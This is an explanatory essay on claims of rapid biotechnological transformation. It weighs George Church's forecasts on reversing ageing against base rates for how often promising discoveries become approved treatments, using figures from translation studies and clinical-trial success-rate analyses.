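# Claims of rapid biotechnological transformation: the "larger population" argument and the gap between breakthroughs and applications

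## What do claims of rapid biotechnological transformation say, and what is the "larger population" argument against them?

Biotechnology is the use of living systems to make products or solve problems. Breeders practised it on crops and animals for thousands of years, and its modern form began about half a century ago, when biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms. Ever since, scientists, companies and journalists have forecast that it would soon bring cures for the major diseases and reliable control over living things. Herper (2022), in *Here's why we're not prepared for the next wave of biotech innovation*, recalled the entrepreneur Jonathan Rothberg using the phrase "biology's century" in 2010 to promote a tabletop machine for reading DNA. The phrase had been in use since the 1990s, when the Human Genome Project was working to read all of human DNA.

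Biotechnology has already delivered a good deal. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the American bioeconomy is worth around 5 percent of gross domestic product, most of it in agriculture, medicines and industrial materials. The dispute is over the narrower forecast that a particular breakthrough will soon bring a transformation. A breakthrough here means a finding or tool that someone presents as opening the way to a major use. A transformation means a change large enough to show in population-wide figures, such as death rates from major diseases, within about ten years.

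The "larger population" argument against such forecasts is that any one breakthrough belongs to a larger population of breakthroughs that prompted similar promises, and few of those breakthroughs soon came into wide use. A forecaster should therefore consider how often the earlier promises came true before judging the merits of the new finding. The name is not a standard term and has no known originator, but psychologists who study forecasting have worked out the same reasoning under other names.

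### Genes, and what it means to read, write and edit them

All living things are made of cells. Cells contain DNA, a long chain built from four kinds of chemical units, called bases, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. A gene is a stretch of DNA whose order of bases specifies a molecule that the cell can build, usually a protein. Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions, such as speeding up chemical reactions and carrying signals, and a protein's shape largely determines what it can do. Nearly every cell in a human body has the same genes, about 20,000 of which specify proteins. A nerve cell differs from a liver cell mainly in which genes are active.

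Reading DNA, or sequencing, means finding the order of the bases in a molecule and storing it as text. Writing DNA, or synthesis, means using a machine to build a molecule that matches a text. Editing means changing the DNA that a cell already has. The best-known editing tool, CRISPR, uses a short guide molecule to bring a cutting protein to a chosen spot, and the sequence changes when the cell repairs the cut. Gene therapy uses such methods to treat patients by adding genes to their cells or changing the ones already there. The shell of a virus often carries the new DNA into the cells.

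Reading and writing DNA have become very cheap. In *A billion years of evolution in a single afternoon*, a June 2025 interview with the geneticist George Church, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that over a couple of decades the cost of sequencing had fallen a millionfold and the cost of synthesis a thousandfold. Understanding of what genes do has lagged behind. Stanford University reports that even the simplest and most closely studied microbes need more than seventy genes whose functions are unknown. A laboratory can therefore write a gene without error and still have to find out by experiment what it does to the organism. This falls short of reliable control, the ability to specify a change in a living system and get it nearly every time without serious side effects.

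Church uses height to illustrate how uneven the path from genes to traits can be. About 10,000 genes influence height, each by a tiny amount, so doctors can do very little with the full list. Growth hormone, however, can by itself make a person extremely short or extremely tall, and doctors use it in seven different treatments. Medicine can move fast when a single factor has such a large effect, but nobody can tell in advance which diseases have one.

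### The path from a laboratory to patients

Translation is the process of taking a laboratory finding through human testing and into use. Researchers usually test a candidate treatment first in cells in a dish and then in animals, where they look for the intended effect and for toxic side effects. In the United States, the developer then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test it in people, submitting the animal results, manufacturing details and a trial plan. The agency has 30 days to respond. Three phases of trials follow. *Step 3*, an FDA guide for patients, gives their usual size and length.

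| Phase | Participants | Length | What researchers want to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | What dose the body tolerates, and with what side effects |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | More about safety, and first signs of benefit |
| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the treatment benefits a specific group of patients |

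The phases take about two to seven years in total if they run back to back. Phase II trials are too small to settle whether a drug helps, and some side effects are so rare or slow to develop that they appear only in Phase III. According to the FDA, about 70 percent of drugs move on from Phase I, and about 33 percent move on from Phase II. One reason many drop out is weak predictive validity, which means that results in laboratory or animal models are a poor match for results in patients, as when a drug works in mice but not in people.

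After a treatment is approved, doctors still have to prescribe it and someone has to pay for it. Researchers who study translation divide the path from basic science to public benefit into stages. In the version that *Implementation research in Primary Care (Part 1)* sets out, T0 is basic science, T1 covers Phases I and II, T2 is Phase III, T3 carries the results into ordinary practice, and T4 measures the benefit to society. *Public health in the genomic era*, a 2011 review, cites an estimate that less than 3 percent of more than 350,000 articles on human genetics and genomics dealt with T2 or later stages. Hundreds of basic papers may feed a single trial, so this figure is not a failure rate, but it does help explain why readers of science news hear mostly about the earliest stages.

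### Five claims that pass for one

When someone announces that a new tool "works", the word can stand for any of five claims. They form a ladder:

1. **Dish.** The tool works on cells or molecules outside a body.
2. **Animal.** It works in a living animal, most often a mouse.
3. **Selected patients.** It works in people whom researchers have chosen for a trial and watch closely.
4. **Approval.** Regulators license it. It is now an application, a treatment or product that people can actually get.
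5. **Population.** It changes figures for a whole population, such as death rates or years of healthy life.

Each claim can be true while the next one up is false, and evidence for a lower claim is only weak evidence for a higher one. Attempts to make old cells young again show how far apart the claims can be. Max (2026), in *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?*, traces this work from 2005, when Shinya Yamanaka found that the proteins from four genes could turn a mature cell nearly back into a stem cell, the unspecialised kind from which other cells develop. This worked in a dish, but outside it the same proteins killed cells or caused uncontrolled growth and cancer until Juan Carlos Izpisua Belmonte found a way to dose them. In 2016 Belmonte's treated mice, which had a disease of premature ageing, lived on average 30 percent longer than untreated ones. The first human trial began in April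 2026, with an injection into the eye of a man with glaucoma. This Phase I trial will enrol 12 patients and may last five years, and its only official purpose is to show that the injection does no harm.

So the idea took 21 years to get from the dish to the start of testing in patients. Belmonte is an enthusiast, but his forecast allowed for the steps in between. At the time of the mouse experiment, he correctly predicted that a human trial was ten years away.

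Biotechnological breakthroughs sometimes reach wide use quickly. Church points out in the interview with Patel that COVID-19 vaccines won approval in about a year and that about 6 billion people took them. Any argument from the historical record has to include this case too.

### Where Church's forecasts stand on the ladder

Church, who works at Harvard Medical School, is a good example of a forecaster with strong claims, because he is an insider. He helped pioneer both human genome sequencing and gene editing, and he has co-founded dozens of companies. Over a period of ten years, he has also made forecasts about reversing ageing.

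In 2015 a journalist reported that Church was confident he could reverse ageing in humans within five or six years. *Interesting Comments by George Church* (2015), published by Fight Aging!, a website that campaigns for treatments against ageing, reprinted the passage. That December, Church said he was still on track and that age reversal was already happening in mice. His evidence was therefore at the "animal" level, while his promise was at the "selected patients" level or higher. He also spoke of everyone taking gene therapy and of retired people going back to work, which are claims at the "population" level. The five or six years ended in 2021 at the latest, and the trial that Max describes, in one eye of each of a dozen patients, began five years after that.

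Church next predicted that "we are about to end the aging process", again within five years, and this time an interviewer asked what he meant. In Fight Aging!'s *A Short Interview with George Church on Genetics* (2017), he said it seemed plausible that some gene therapies would be in approved clinical trials in dogs within five years, and in humans soon after, though getting the genes into cells remained a major challenge. Someone who read only the headline, which was a claim about the population, would have had no way of knowing that he meant trials in animals, followed by a first step towards treating patients.

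Church gives later dates when he spells out the steps. In Fight Aging!'s *George Church Discusses Gene Therapies*, he answers "I don't know" when asked how far away age reversal is, then guesses at dog trials within a year or two, human trials two years later, and eight more years to complete them. That makes eleven or twelve years to the end of testing in selected patients. He gave a similar total in CBS News' *A Harvard geneticist's goal*, with a veterinary product in perhaps a couple of years and another ten years for human trials. He said researchers had already shown age reversal in animals in about eight different ways, and listed faster reactions, better cognition and the repair of damaged tissue. These are only parts of ageing, and an animal that gains all of them may still die at the usual age. In the same programme he expected pig organs to enter human trials in two to five years,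 followed by up to ten more years of testing. That forecast covers use in selected patients and then approval.

Church made his highest claims in the 2025 interview with Patel. He said he would not be surprised if 2050 were the point at which medicine adds at least a year to life expectancy every year. He thought biotechnology might be close to "the big payoff", or to its beginning. Asked whether the world would have ten or a hundred times as many drugs by 2040, he replied that a hundredfold increase would not be completely surprising. The claim about life expectancy is at the top of the ladder, and the one about drugs is at "approval". He hedged all of these claims, saying that estimates like his deserve "a big grain of salt", that he was not pinning down a particular year, and that nothing today comes close to delivering a gene to every cell in the body. He also said that 2040 is perhaps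 two cycles of FDA approval away. By that estimate, a drug would have to start its cycle by about 2032 to arrive by 2040, which leaves little time for ideas that nobody has had yet to produce a hundredfold increase.

Church also thinks genetic counselling is more important than gene therapy for rare inherited diseases. This claim is better supported than his others but gets much less attention. Through counselling, couples learn before they have children whether both carry the same harmful gene. He cites Dor Yeshorim, a community programme that has worked this way since 1985. It has eliminated or greatly reduced several serious diseases across a whole community, using a technique that reads DNA without changing it.

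### The argument, step by step

With the ladder in place the "larger population" argument can take an exact form:

1. In what people know at the time of its announcement, the new breakthrough resembles earlier ones.
2. Few of those earlier breakthroughs reached wide use within the time their promoters promised.
3. Nothing that anyone knows about the new breakthrough sets it far apart from the earlier ones.
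4. Therefore its chance of reaching wide use within the promised time is low.

Forecasters call the group of earlier cases a reference class, and the share of them that had a given outcome a base rate. If a hundred comparable breakthroughs carried a ten-year promise and five kept it, the base rate is 5 percent, and that is the starting estimate for the next one. (The numbers are invented.)

A fair comparison between a new tool and earlier breakthroughs uses only what people could have known about each one when it was announced. A tool that went on to succeed looks special in hindsight, and next to it a new and unproven tool may look either ordinary or like its natural successor. The comparison must also include every breakthrough that looked equally promising at its announcement, even those now forgotten.

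All three premises are empirical, but they are tested in different ways. Whether few earlier breakthroughs arrived on time can be checked by counting, once someone has defined a breakthrough, wide use and a promise. *The myth of the biotech revolution* (2007) is one attempt to settle this question. It concludes that the evidence does not support the existence of a revolution, and that policy built on the idea overestimates the speed and extent of change. Whether the new case resembles the earlier ones takes judgement as well as facts, since any two discoveries are alike in some respects and unlike in others. The premise that nothing sets the new case apart is the easiest to refute. A critic needs to show that the case has a feature that was common among the few successes and rare among the failures, and a single good Phase III trial could provide one. The step from the premises to the conclusion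 is a rule of reasoning that no experiment can test: if nothing distinguishes a case from its class, its chances are those of the class.

Church disputes both the argument's account of the past and its relevance to the present. When Patel asked why cheap sequencing and CRISPR had not brought a burst of new drugs or cures for Alzheimer's disease and cancer, Church answered that in part they had, citing cures for rare diseases, vaccines, and an industry worth perhaps a trillion dollars. His larger point is that conditions have changed. He says that the cost of the tools keeps falling exponentially, that artificial intelligence improves protein design so that fewer candidates should fail, and that regulators have learned to move faster. If he is right about these changes, the new cases differ from the earlier ones, and the base rate is out of date.

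Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that any one breakthrough is unlikely to come into wide use within the promised time. A forecast of five years fails if the treatment takes 25, however much the treatment helps patients. Many breakthroughs together can also produce several treatments even if each is unlikely to succeed. If laboratories announce 200 breakthroughs a year and each has a 2 percent chance, someone who predicts failure every time will be right about 98 percent of them, but an average of four a year will still lead to widely used treatments.

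### The outside view and the inside view

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) divided the information a forecaster can use into two types. Singular information is about the case at hand, and distributional information is about how similar cases turned out. In a forecast of a new novel's sales, the plot and the author's style are singular information, and the sales of novels in general are distributional. Kahneman and Tversky found that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable. They called forecasting from the details of the case the "internal approach" and forecasting from the record of similar cases the "external approach". These are now usually called the inside view and the outside view. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) attributed overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view.

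Kahneman's favourite example came from a textbook he was writing with a team. As he tells it in McKinsey Quarterly, he asked everyone to write down privately how long the draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked a team member who was an expert on curricula how similar teams had fared. According to Collins in *The outside view*, the expert replied that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated this team as slightly below average. He had known how the other teams fared when he wrote down his own estimate, but he hadn't taken it into account, and his estimate was much like everybody else's. The book took eight years, and nobody ever used it.

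The inside view errs towards optimism partly because it overlooks how small risks add up. Kahneman and Tversky use the example of a building, which is finished on time only if no delivery comes late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. A treatment has to get past a similar series of obstacles. A scientist who looks at them one at a time might see a 90 percent chance of clearing each, but if there are ten and they are independent, the chance of clearing them all is only about 35 percent.

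People also match their forecasts to their impressions. An editor who finds a manuscript more impressive than nineteen out of twenty will tend to predict sales in the top 5 percent. Because impressions predict sales poorly, the forecast should fall between that figure and the average for such books, and closer to the average the less reliable the impressions are. The same correction applies to an impressive laboratory result. Kahneman and Tversky add that knowing a case well, or being deeply involved in it, makes it seem unique and the record of similar cases seem irrelevant, and both conditions apply to the inventor of a tool.

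Nobody is immune to this, including critics of hype. An article at Fight Aging! takes the outside view of Church's short-term programme, calling it more of the pharmaceutical tinkering that had achieved little of practical use in decades. But it takes the inside view of drugs that clear out worn-out cells, which its author favours, and agrees that the first treatments are only a few years off because of the drugs' recent progress.

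Kahneman and Tversky raise a difficulty for the "larger population" argument when they list the date by which someone will find an effective cure for leukaemia among problems so singular that the forecaster has little or no distributional information. If they are right, there may be no useful class of comparable cases for the kind of forecast at issue. Their paper also suggests a way around this problem. They note that the cost of a new product is hard to compare across technologies, but the percentage by which projects overrun their budgets is easier to compare because it depends much more on how realistic planners are than on the product. The equivalent in medicine is how late promised treatments usually arrive, if they arrive at all, and there is a record of that. They also warned that no one had yet systematically tested their procedures, and they claimed only that the outside view offers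 "some protection against completely unrealistic predictions".

### Why the failures are hard to see

Most people who doubt the premise about the record do so because they can think of so many successes, such as vaccines, growth hormone and the first cures for rare diseases. They are relying on what psychologists call the availability heuristic, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. It misleads here because a success leaves behind a product, a company and perhaps a Nobel Prize, while a failure usually disappears from the news.

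Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers*, measured how strong this effect is in one part of medicine. They searched for newspaper coverage of a database of 4,723 studies that linked a risk factor or a biological marker to a disease, and compared each covered study with a later analysis that pooled all the evidence on the same link. Newspapers covered 53 studies that were the first on their question, and the pooled evidence confirmed 18 of them. The other 35 were the subject of 234 newspaper articles, but only four articles reported that such a claim had not been confirmed. Newspapers covered none of the 174 first studies in the database that found no effect.

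These were studies of causes and markers. The researchers deliberately left out treatment trials because drug companies influence how the press covers them. The percentages therefore do not apply to cures, though the mechanism very likely does. Someone who read the newspapers regularly would have seen 35 discoveries that did not hold up and had almost no chance to learn that they had failed, so a base rate of success estimated from memory would be far too high.

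Memory can also undercount successes. A treatment that gradually comes into use 30 years after the first excitement attracts little attention, and people may go on counting the original discovery as a disappointment. Researchers can avoid both errors if they list breakthroughs by announcement date, before anyone knows how they turned out, and follow up every one.

### A different argument, about the number of scientists

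The "larger population" argument is easy to confuse with a different argument about the population of researchers. More scientists will report more breakthroughs even if applications come no faster than before, so a run of exciting announcements may reflect only the growing number of scientists.

Suppose 1,000 laboratories each announce one breakthrough every ten years, which makes 100 a year, and four of those lead to treatments. If the number of laboratories doubles, the public hears of 200 breakthroughs a year, and the field seems to be moving twice as fast. But if only four a year still lead to treatments, patients get no more new treatments than before, and the share of breakthroughs that lead to treatments has dropped from 4 percent to 2 percent.

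A new tool can attract many researchers quickly. Church told Patel that when his laboratory and that of Feng Zhang, another developer of gene editing, released CRISPR, each received 10,000 requests within two months from people who wanted to copy the system. He hopes for a similar rush into designing new proteins and materials, because he thinks the small number of people doing this work will be the main limit on its progress. The newcomers will produce more results in lab dishes and in mice, but if the time and cost of human trials limit the supply of treatments, extra laboratories will do little to increase it.

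The argument from the gap between breakthroughs and applications is about the odds that a single breakthrough will succeed, and it would be just as strong if the number of scientists had never changed. Even if most breakthroughs succeeded, the "larger population" argument would still hold, because it is about what a rising count of them proves. Growth in the workforce could also affect the odds for a single breakthrough. If it has lowered the share of announcements that lead to treatments, then a base rate from earlier decades, when fewer people were announcing breakthroughs, overestimates the odds for today's.

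## How often, and how soon, do promising discoveries become treatments?

To find out how often promising discoveries become treatments, researchers need a list of past discoveries that includes the forgotten ones. Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, searched six major basic science journals and found 101 articles from 1979 to 1983 that clearly stated that the technology they described could lead to a new way of treating or preventing disease. They then checked what had become of each technology by October 2002, about 19 to 24 years later.

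By that date, 27 of the 101 technologies had been tested in at least one published randomised trial, which assigns patients by chance to the new treatment or a comparison. Of these, 19 had a favourable result in at least one trial. Five of the 101, or about one in 20, had a licence, and doctors used only one of those five extensively for its licensed purpose.

Most losses came early, since 74 technologies never reached a randomised trial. But 14 of the 19 with a favourable trial still had no licence. Waiting longer would probably have added few successes, because a technology with no published human study after 10 to 12 years rarely got one later.

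These figures are good evidence for judging the claim that few earlier breakthroughs arrived on time, because the researchers chose the articles for their promises, not their results. However, all the articles predate cheap sequencing and CRISPR, and the sample is small enough that the true licensing rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11 percent. The researchers also recorded whether a technology arrived, not whether it met a deadline. If 5 percent arrived within about 20 years, the share that arrived within five or ten years cannot be higher and is probably lower.

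### A second count, in cancer research

Waters and Prasad (2021), in *How often do highly promising cancer biology discoveries translate into effective treatments?*, did a similar count for cancer but chose articles by their wording. They searched a medical database for articles from 1999 to 2009 that mentioned cancer together with "highly promising", "groundbreaking", "landmark" or "breakthrough". They kept those about treatment or prevention still being tested in cells, animals or non-randomized human trials, along with reviews and commentaries on such work. That left 88 articles, which made 70 distinct claims.

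By June 2020, after a median of 15 years, 17 of the 88 articles (19.3 percent) had a match in clinical practice. If each claim counts only once, 12 of 70 (17.1 percent) had a match.

The adopted treatments often did less than patients would hope for from a breakthrough. For 12 of the 17, the main outcome in the decisive trial was a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in such as the time before a tumour starts growing again. Only eight of the 17 (9.1 percent of the 88 articles) involved drugs that made patients live longer, by a median of 2.8 months. Survival is an unfair test for some of the other nine, though. Two were about a vaccine against the virus that causes cervical cancer. Its trials counted precancerous growths, because showing an effect on deaths among healthy people would take far longer than a trial allows.

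### Why one count gives 5 percent and the other 19

Chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap this large. A sample of 88 with 17 successes fits an underlying rate of about 12 to 29 percent, which does not overlap with the range for the older study. Follow-up doesn't explain it either, because the older study had the longer follow-up and the lower rate. (Waters and Prasad put the older study's follow-up at 12 years, but its own dates imply about 20.)

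Much of the difference probably comes from how far along the discoveries were when the articles appeared. Nine of the 17 adoptions in the cancer study came within five years of the article, including five within a year. Human trials take years, so a drug approved a few months after an article had already been through most of its trials when the article appeared. One item, from a 2005 issue of *Health News*, had "FDA approval anticipated" in its title. The articles in the older study came from basic science journals, and most of their technologies still had to go through the whole development process.

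After removing the nine quick adoptions, eight of the other 79 articles succeeded, or 10 percent. That figure is somewhat too low, because it leaves out late-stage drugs that succeeded but keeps those that failed. Still, it suggests that the head start explains a large part of the gap.

Waters and Prasad were also generous in matching articles to products. They counted three articles on dendritic cells, which direct other immune cells to their targets, as successes because regulators approved one dendritic-cell treatment for prostate cancer in 2010. They matched the *Health News* item, which was about the vaccine Cervarix, to Gardasil, a rival product. They matched an article on immunotherapy for mesothelioma, a cancer that usually starts in the lining of the lungs, to bevacizumab, which elsewhere in their list represents treatments that block the growth of blood vessels. Loose matching makes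 sense for judging whether a general idea ever led to anything. But the "larger population" argument is about whether a particular breakthrough will deliver, and 19 percent is too high a rate for that.

### From the first animal study to approval

Many announcements of breakthroughs rest on results in animals. To measure what usually happens next, Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, collected 122 systematic reviews (literature surveys that follow a fixed search procedure) of how therapies had moved from animals to people. The reviews covered 54 diseases and 367 therapies, including surgery and diets as well as drugs. Some accounts give 376 therapies, a figure from the one-sentence summary that accompanies the abstract, but the abstract and the results table both give 367, so 376 probably has two digits swapped.

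Of the 367 therapies, 165 (45 percent) had reached some kind of human study, 132 (36 percent) a randomised trial and 14 (4 percent) approval. The better-known figures of 50, 40 and 5 percent cover only the 281 therapies whose first animal study was more than ten years old. Leaving out the newer therapies is sensible because they had less time to advance to these stages.

The 5 percent is an average over very different fields. Of the 281 therapies, 166 were for diseases of the heart and circulation, including stroke, and only about 1 percent of those won approval, compared with roughly 10 percent of the others. The rate for cancer was 20 percent, but that is only three of 15 therapies. A forecaster who applies the 5 percent to a new arthritis treatment, for example, is relying mostly on the record of treatments for cardiac arrest and stroke.

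Stroke research has a particularly poor record. Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, describes a survey of 1,026 acute stroke treatments tested in animals. Those chosen for human trials had limited the damage in animals no better than the rest. Ineichen and colleagues note that the animals in such experiments are often young and healthy, while stroke patients tend to be old and have several other illnesses. In cardiac arrest research, animals typically got the drug about 9.5 minutes after the heart stopped and patients after about 19.4 minutes, so a drug that works only when given early could succeed in animals but fail in patients.

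### What the 5 percent figure can and cannot show

The figure was soon used in the dispute over animal experiments. In *New study finds that "just 5% of animal-tested drugs" make it to market* (2024), Magee, who writes for a British organisation that defends animal research, objected that approval comes at the end of a long process in which animal tests play only a small part. Sueur (2026), in *The 5% Problem*, agrees on this point, although he wants to replace animal experiments. A therapy can miss approval because the money runs out, the product is hard to manufacture or the trial is poorly designed, and none of these means that the animal results were misleading.

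Most failures do seem to be biological, however. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six decades of published data on drugs that failed in human trials. On average, 77 percent of the failures came from problems such as poor safety, weak effects or the way the body absorbs the drug. The rest include business decisions and cases where the company gave no reason. Filipova and colleagues also favour non-animal methods, and their critics dispute how much of the failure is due to animal models. That dispute hardly matters for a base rate, because patients go without the treatment whatever the cause.

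Magee's main counterargument relies on another number from the study, an 86 percent agreement between positive results in animals and in people. Ineichen and colleagues calculated this number as the share of human studies with positive results divided by the share of animal studies with positive results. Magee takes it to mean that 86 percent of positive animal results led to positive results in human trials. Suppose eight of ten therapies work in mice and seven of the ten work in people. The ratio is about 88 percent whichever seven work in people. But if those seven include the two that failed in mice, only five of the eight successes in mice carried over to people, or about 63 percent.

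Even a true match in early studies would be a poor guide to approval. For the 62 therapies in this comparison, 79 percent of the animal studies were positive, compared with 61 percent of all human studies and 50 percent of the randomised trials. Ineichen and colleagues think the most likely reason results worsened under stricter testing is that animal studies and early human trials often lack safeguards such as random assignment, so both overstate the benefits.

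A more serious weakness is that the study includes only therapies already covered in a review of translation, and its authors suspect that such reviews are more common in fields where something has worked. That would make the 5 percent too high. Counts that start from the animal studies themselves avoid this problem, but there are few of them. The review *Animal to human translation* mentions one, by Hackam and a colleague, who followed highly cited animal studies and found that about a third led to randomised trials. That is close to the 36 to 40 percent in the larger study, even though highly cited studies ought to do better than average.

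### From the first human trial to approval

Once a drug enters human trials, the records are much better, because companies pay for databases that track their competitors. The usual measure is the likelihood of approval, the share of drug candidates entering Phase I that regulators eventually approve. Analysts generally work out the chance of getting through each stage and multiply. The next table gives three such analyses. The figures for the two earlier periods are from Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, who summarise earlier work, and those for the latest are from Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*

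| Stage | 2003–2011 | 2011–2020 | 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I to Phase II | 64% | 52.0% | 47.3% |
| Phase II to Phase III | 32% | 28.9% | 28.0% |
| Phase III to application for approval | 60% | 57.8% | 55.0% |
| Application to approval | 83% | 90.6% | 91.8% |
| **Likelihood of approval from Phase I** | **10.4%** | **7.9%** | **6.7%** |

Phase II, where researchers first look for signs of benefit, has the lowest success rate in every period. Most weak candidates have dropped out before regulators review them, and in the latest figures more than nine in ten applications succeed.

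The middle column comes from an industry study of 9,704 development programmes. According to CPHI Online's *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011-2020*, biologics, which are medicines made from living cells or their products, had a 9.1 percent likelihood of approval, against 5.7 percent for new conventional drugs. The likelihood varies more between diseases. In the figures for 2014 to 2023, it ranges from 19.1 percent for blood diseases to 4.5 percent for lung and airway diseases, with cancer at 4.7 percent.

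The overall success rate has fallen in each successive analysis. Chancellor, who works for the company that sells the data, attributes part of the fall to a change in Phase I, which used to be mainly a safety check in healthy volunteers. Companies now often enrol patients and look for early signs that the drug works, so they drop weak drugs sooner. The share of drugs that passed Phase I fell from over 75 percent in 2006–2008 to under 40 percent in 2021–2023. But success rates in the later phases also fell, though by less, and they should have risen if companies were only catching the same failures earlier. The growing share of programmes for cancer, where the odds are poor, also explains part of the fall.

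Over a longer period the success rate looks fairly steady. Filipova and colleagues found that between 80 and 91 percent of drugs entering trials have failed since the 1960s, with the worst results in the 2000s and 2010s, so even in the best periods only about one in five succeeded. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, writes that success rates across the industry were the same in 2025 as in 2024, although AI-enabled programmes at small companies did better in Phase I. (IQVIA is a company that runs clinical trials and sells data about them.) A year earlier, the IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* reported that success rates rose in Phase III during 2024 but fell in Phases I and II.

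Schuhmacher and colleagues got a much higher figure, 14.3 percent, by a different method. They compared the number of active ingredients that 18 large drug companies had in trials between 2006 and 2022 with the number of new drugs that the FDA approved for those companies. The totals were 2,092 ingredients and 274 approvals, or 13.1 percent. The published 14.3 percent is the average of the 18 companies' rates, which gives a small portfolio as much weight as a large one. The rates ranged from 8.1 percent at AbbVie to 22.8 percent at Amgen.

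Large companies also buy many of their drugs. About 65 percent of the new drugs that leading companies got approved between 2015 and 2021 came from outside, mostly from biotechnology firms. If a large company buys a drug after it has done well in Phase II, similar drugs that failed at small firms do not count in the large company's record. The 13 or 14 percent is therefore a fair estimate for a drug that a large company has chosen to develop, but probably too high for a start-up's first candidate.

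In the animal study, 14 of the 165 therapies that had reached human testing won approval. That is about 8 percent, close to the industry's figures for drugs entering Phase I. The groups differ, since the animal study also includes surgery and diets, but neither set of figures gives much reason to think that a therapy entering human testing has better than a one in seven chance of approval.

### How long the path takes

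Human trials usually take longer than the two to seven years that the FDA's figures imply. According to IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026), the median total clinical development time reached 10 years in 2025. It had fallen from 9.7 years in 2023 to 8.9 in 2024, an IQVIA executive wrote in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). The COVID-19 vaccines are a rare exception to these long timelines.

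Much of the time it takes to develop a treatment is spent waiting. In 2024, the gaps between trials totaled about 17 months, and the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that they grew by three months in 2025. The average time needed to find enough patients also rose, from 14.9 to 16.3 months. These delays don't depend on how good the underlying discovery is, and a better laboratory tool would not by itself shorten them.

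Human trials are also only the last part of the process. Schuhmacher and colleagues give an average of 14 years from the first idea for a new treatment to its launch. The delay is longer when measured from the time someone first makes or isolates the substance. In 2008, Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ioannidis and two colleagues studied treatments that had become famous between 1990 and 2004, each with at least one study that claimed a benefit and was cited more than 1,000 times. They traced each treatment back to the first article or patent on the substance. Science-Based Medicine reports that the median delay from that article or patent to the highly cited study was 24 years, and the middle half of the treatments took between 14 and 44 years. The median was 27 years when measured from the first substance of the same general type.

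Some of those delays overstate how long development takes. The median was 44 years for treatments that later research contradicted or found to have smaller benefits, and 17 years for those that held up. The first group included substances such as vitamin E, which had been available for decades before anyone made large claims for it, but nobody spent those decades developing it into a medicine. Seventeen years is therefore the better guide for a treatment that works, although that period ends with a famous study rather than wide use.

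The choice of starting point can change the measured delay by decades. In 1971 Judah Folkman proposed treating cancer by stopping tumours from growing new blood vessels. Regulators approved bevacizumab, which works this way, for colon cancer in February 2004, 33 years later. Waters and Prasad list the same approval as coming 0.4 years after a 2003 article on a related drug. Both intervals are correct, but only the first indicates how long a new idea takes to reach patients.

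Approved drugs can also take years to reach wide use, or never reach it. *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* covers 190 drugs that regulators approved between 2004 and 2011. Only 49 percent of them appeared on a list of the 3,000 top drugs during their first ten years. Sales are a poor measure of value for rare-disease drugs, which may cure their few patients and never reach such a list. But a transformation has to be visible in statistics for a whole population, and about half of these drugs would have been hard to detect there.

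### Different denominators

People who quote a success rate often don't say what it is a percentage of. Published rates for human trials alone range from under 7 percent to over 25 percent, partly because analysts count different things. If a company tests one drug against five diseases and wins approval for one of them, an analyst who counts drugs records one success out of one, while an analyst who counts programmes (each pairing of a drug and a disease) records one out of five. Chancellor counts programmes and Schuhmacher and colleagues count drugs, which explains some of the gap between their figures of 6.7 and 13.1 percent.

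The figures for cancer seem to contradict each other for the same reason. A cancer drug entering Phase I has a 4.7 percent chance of approval, yet 19 percent of the "breakthrough" articles led to something that doctors use. An article can describe a general approach that many companies then pursue, and it counts as a success even if only one of their twenty attempts produces an approved drug.

The denominator of a success rate can easily change within a single study, as it does in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026). The researchers examined 1,257 experiments from 1990 to 2010 that tested treatments for sudden injuries, such as burns and spinal cord damage, in rats, mice and other small animals. About 20 percent of the experiments led to human trials. The researchers then identified 83 drugs with known results in people, of which three,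 or 3.6 percent, were approved as the first of their kind for the injury in question. They call this the true success rate for new therapies at the animal stage. But all 83 drugs had already reached human trials, so the rate for everything tested in animals must be lower. Multiplying 20 percent by 3.6 percent would not give that rate, because the first figure counts experiments and the second counts drugs.

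The success rate depends just as much on which approvals are counted. Another four of the 83 drugs won approval with some qualification, such as being a later version of an existing type, and 29 won approval for a different condition. Counting all of these gives 36 out of 83, or 43 percent. That figure suits a vague promise that a drug will be useful for something, but the strict figure is more appropriate for a promise to treat spinal injuries.

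Success rates per trial are usually higher than rates per drug. Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026) gives an average of 42 percent, up from 31 percent in 2024, but it covers only diseases with at least 25 positive trials, and choosing diseases by their successes raises the average. A drug also needs several successful trials in a row, so its odds would be much lower than 42 percent even if that figure were unbiased.

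### Unfinished cases that look like failures

A drug that has not been approved yet may still be approved later, so counting it as a failure can understate the success rate. Suppose companies start testing 100 drugs every year, and one in ten is approved after exactly ten years. After 15 years, they will have tested 1,500 drugs but won only 50 approvals, because the drugs from the last ten years have not had time to finish. Researchers who divide approvals by drugs tested would report a success rate of about 3 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent. The error is worst in a fast-growing field, where most of the drugs are recent.

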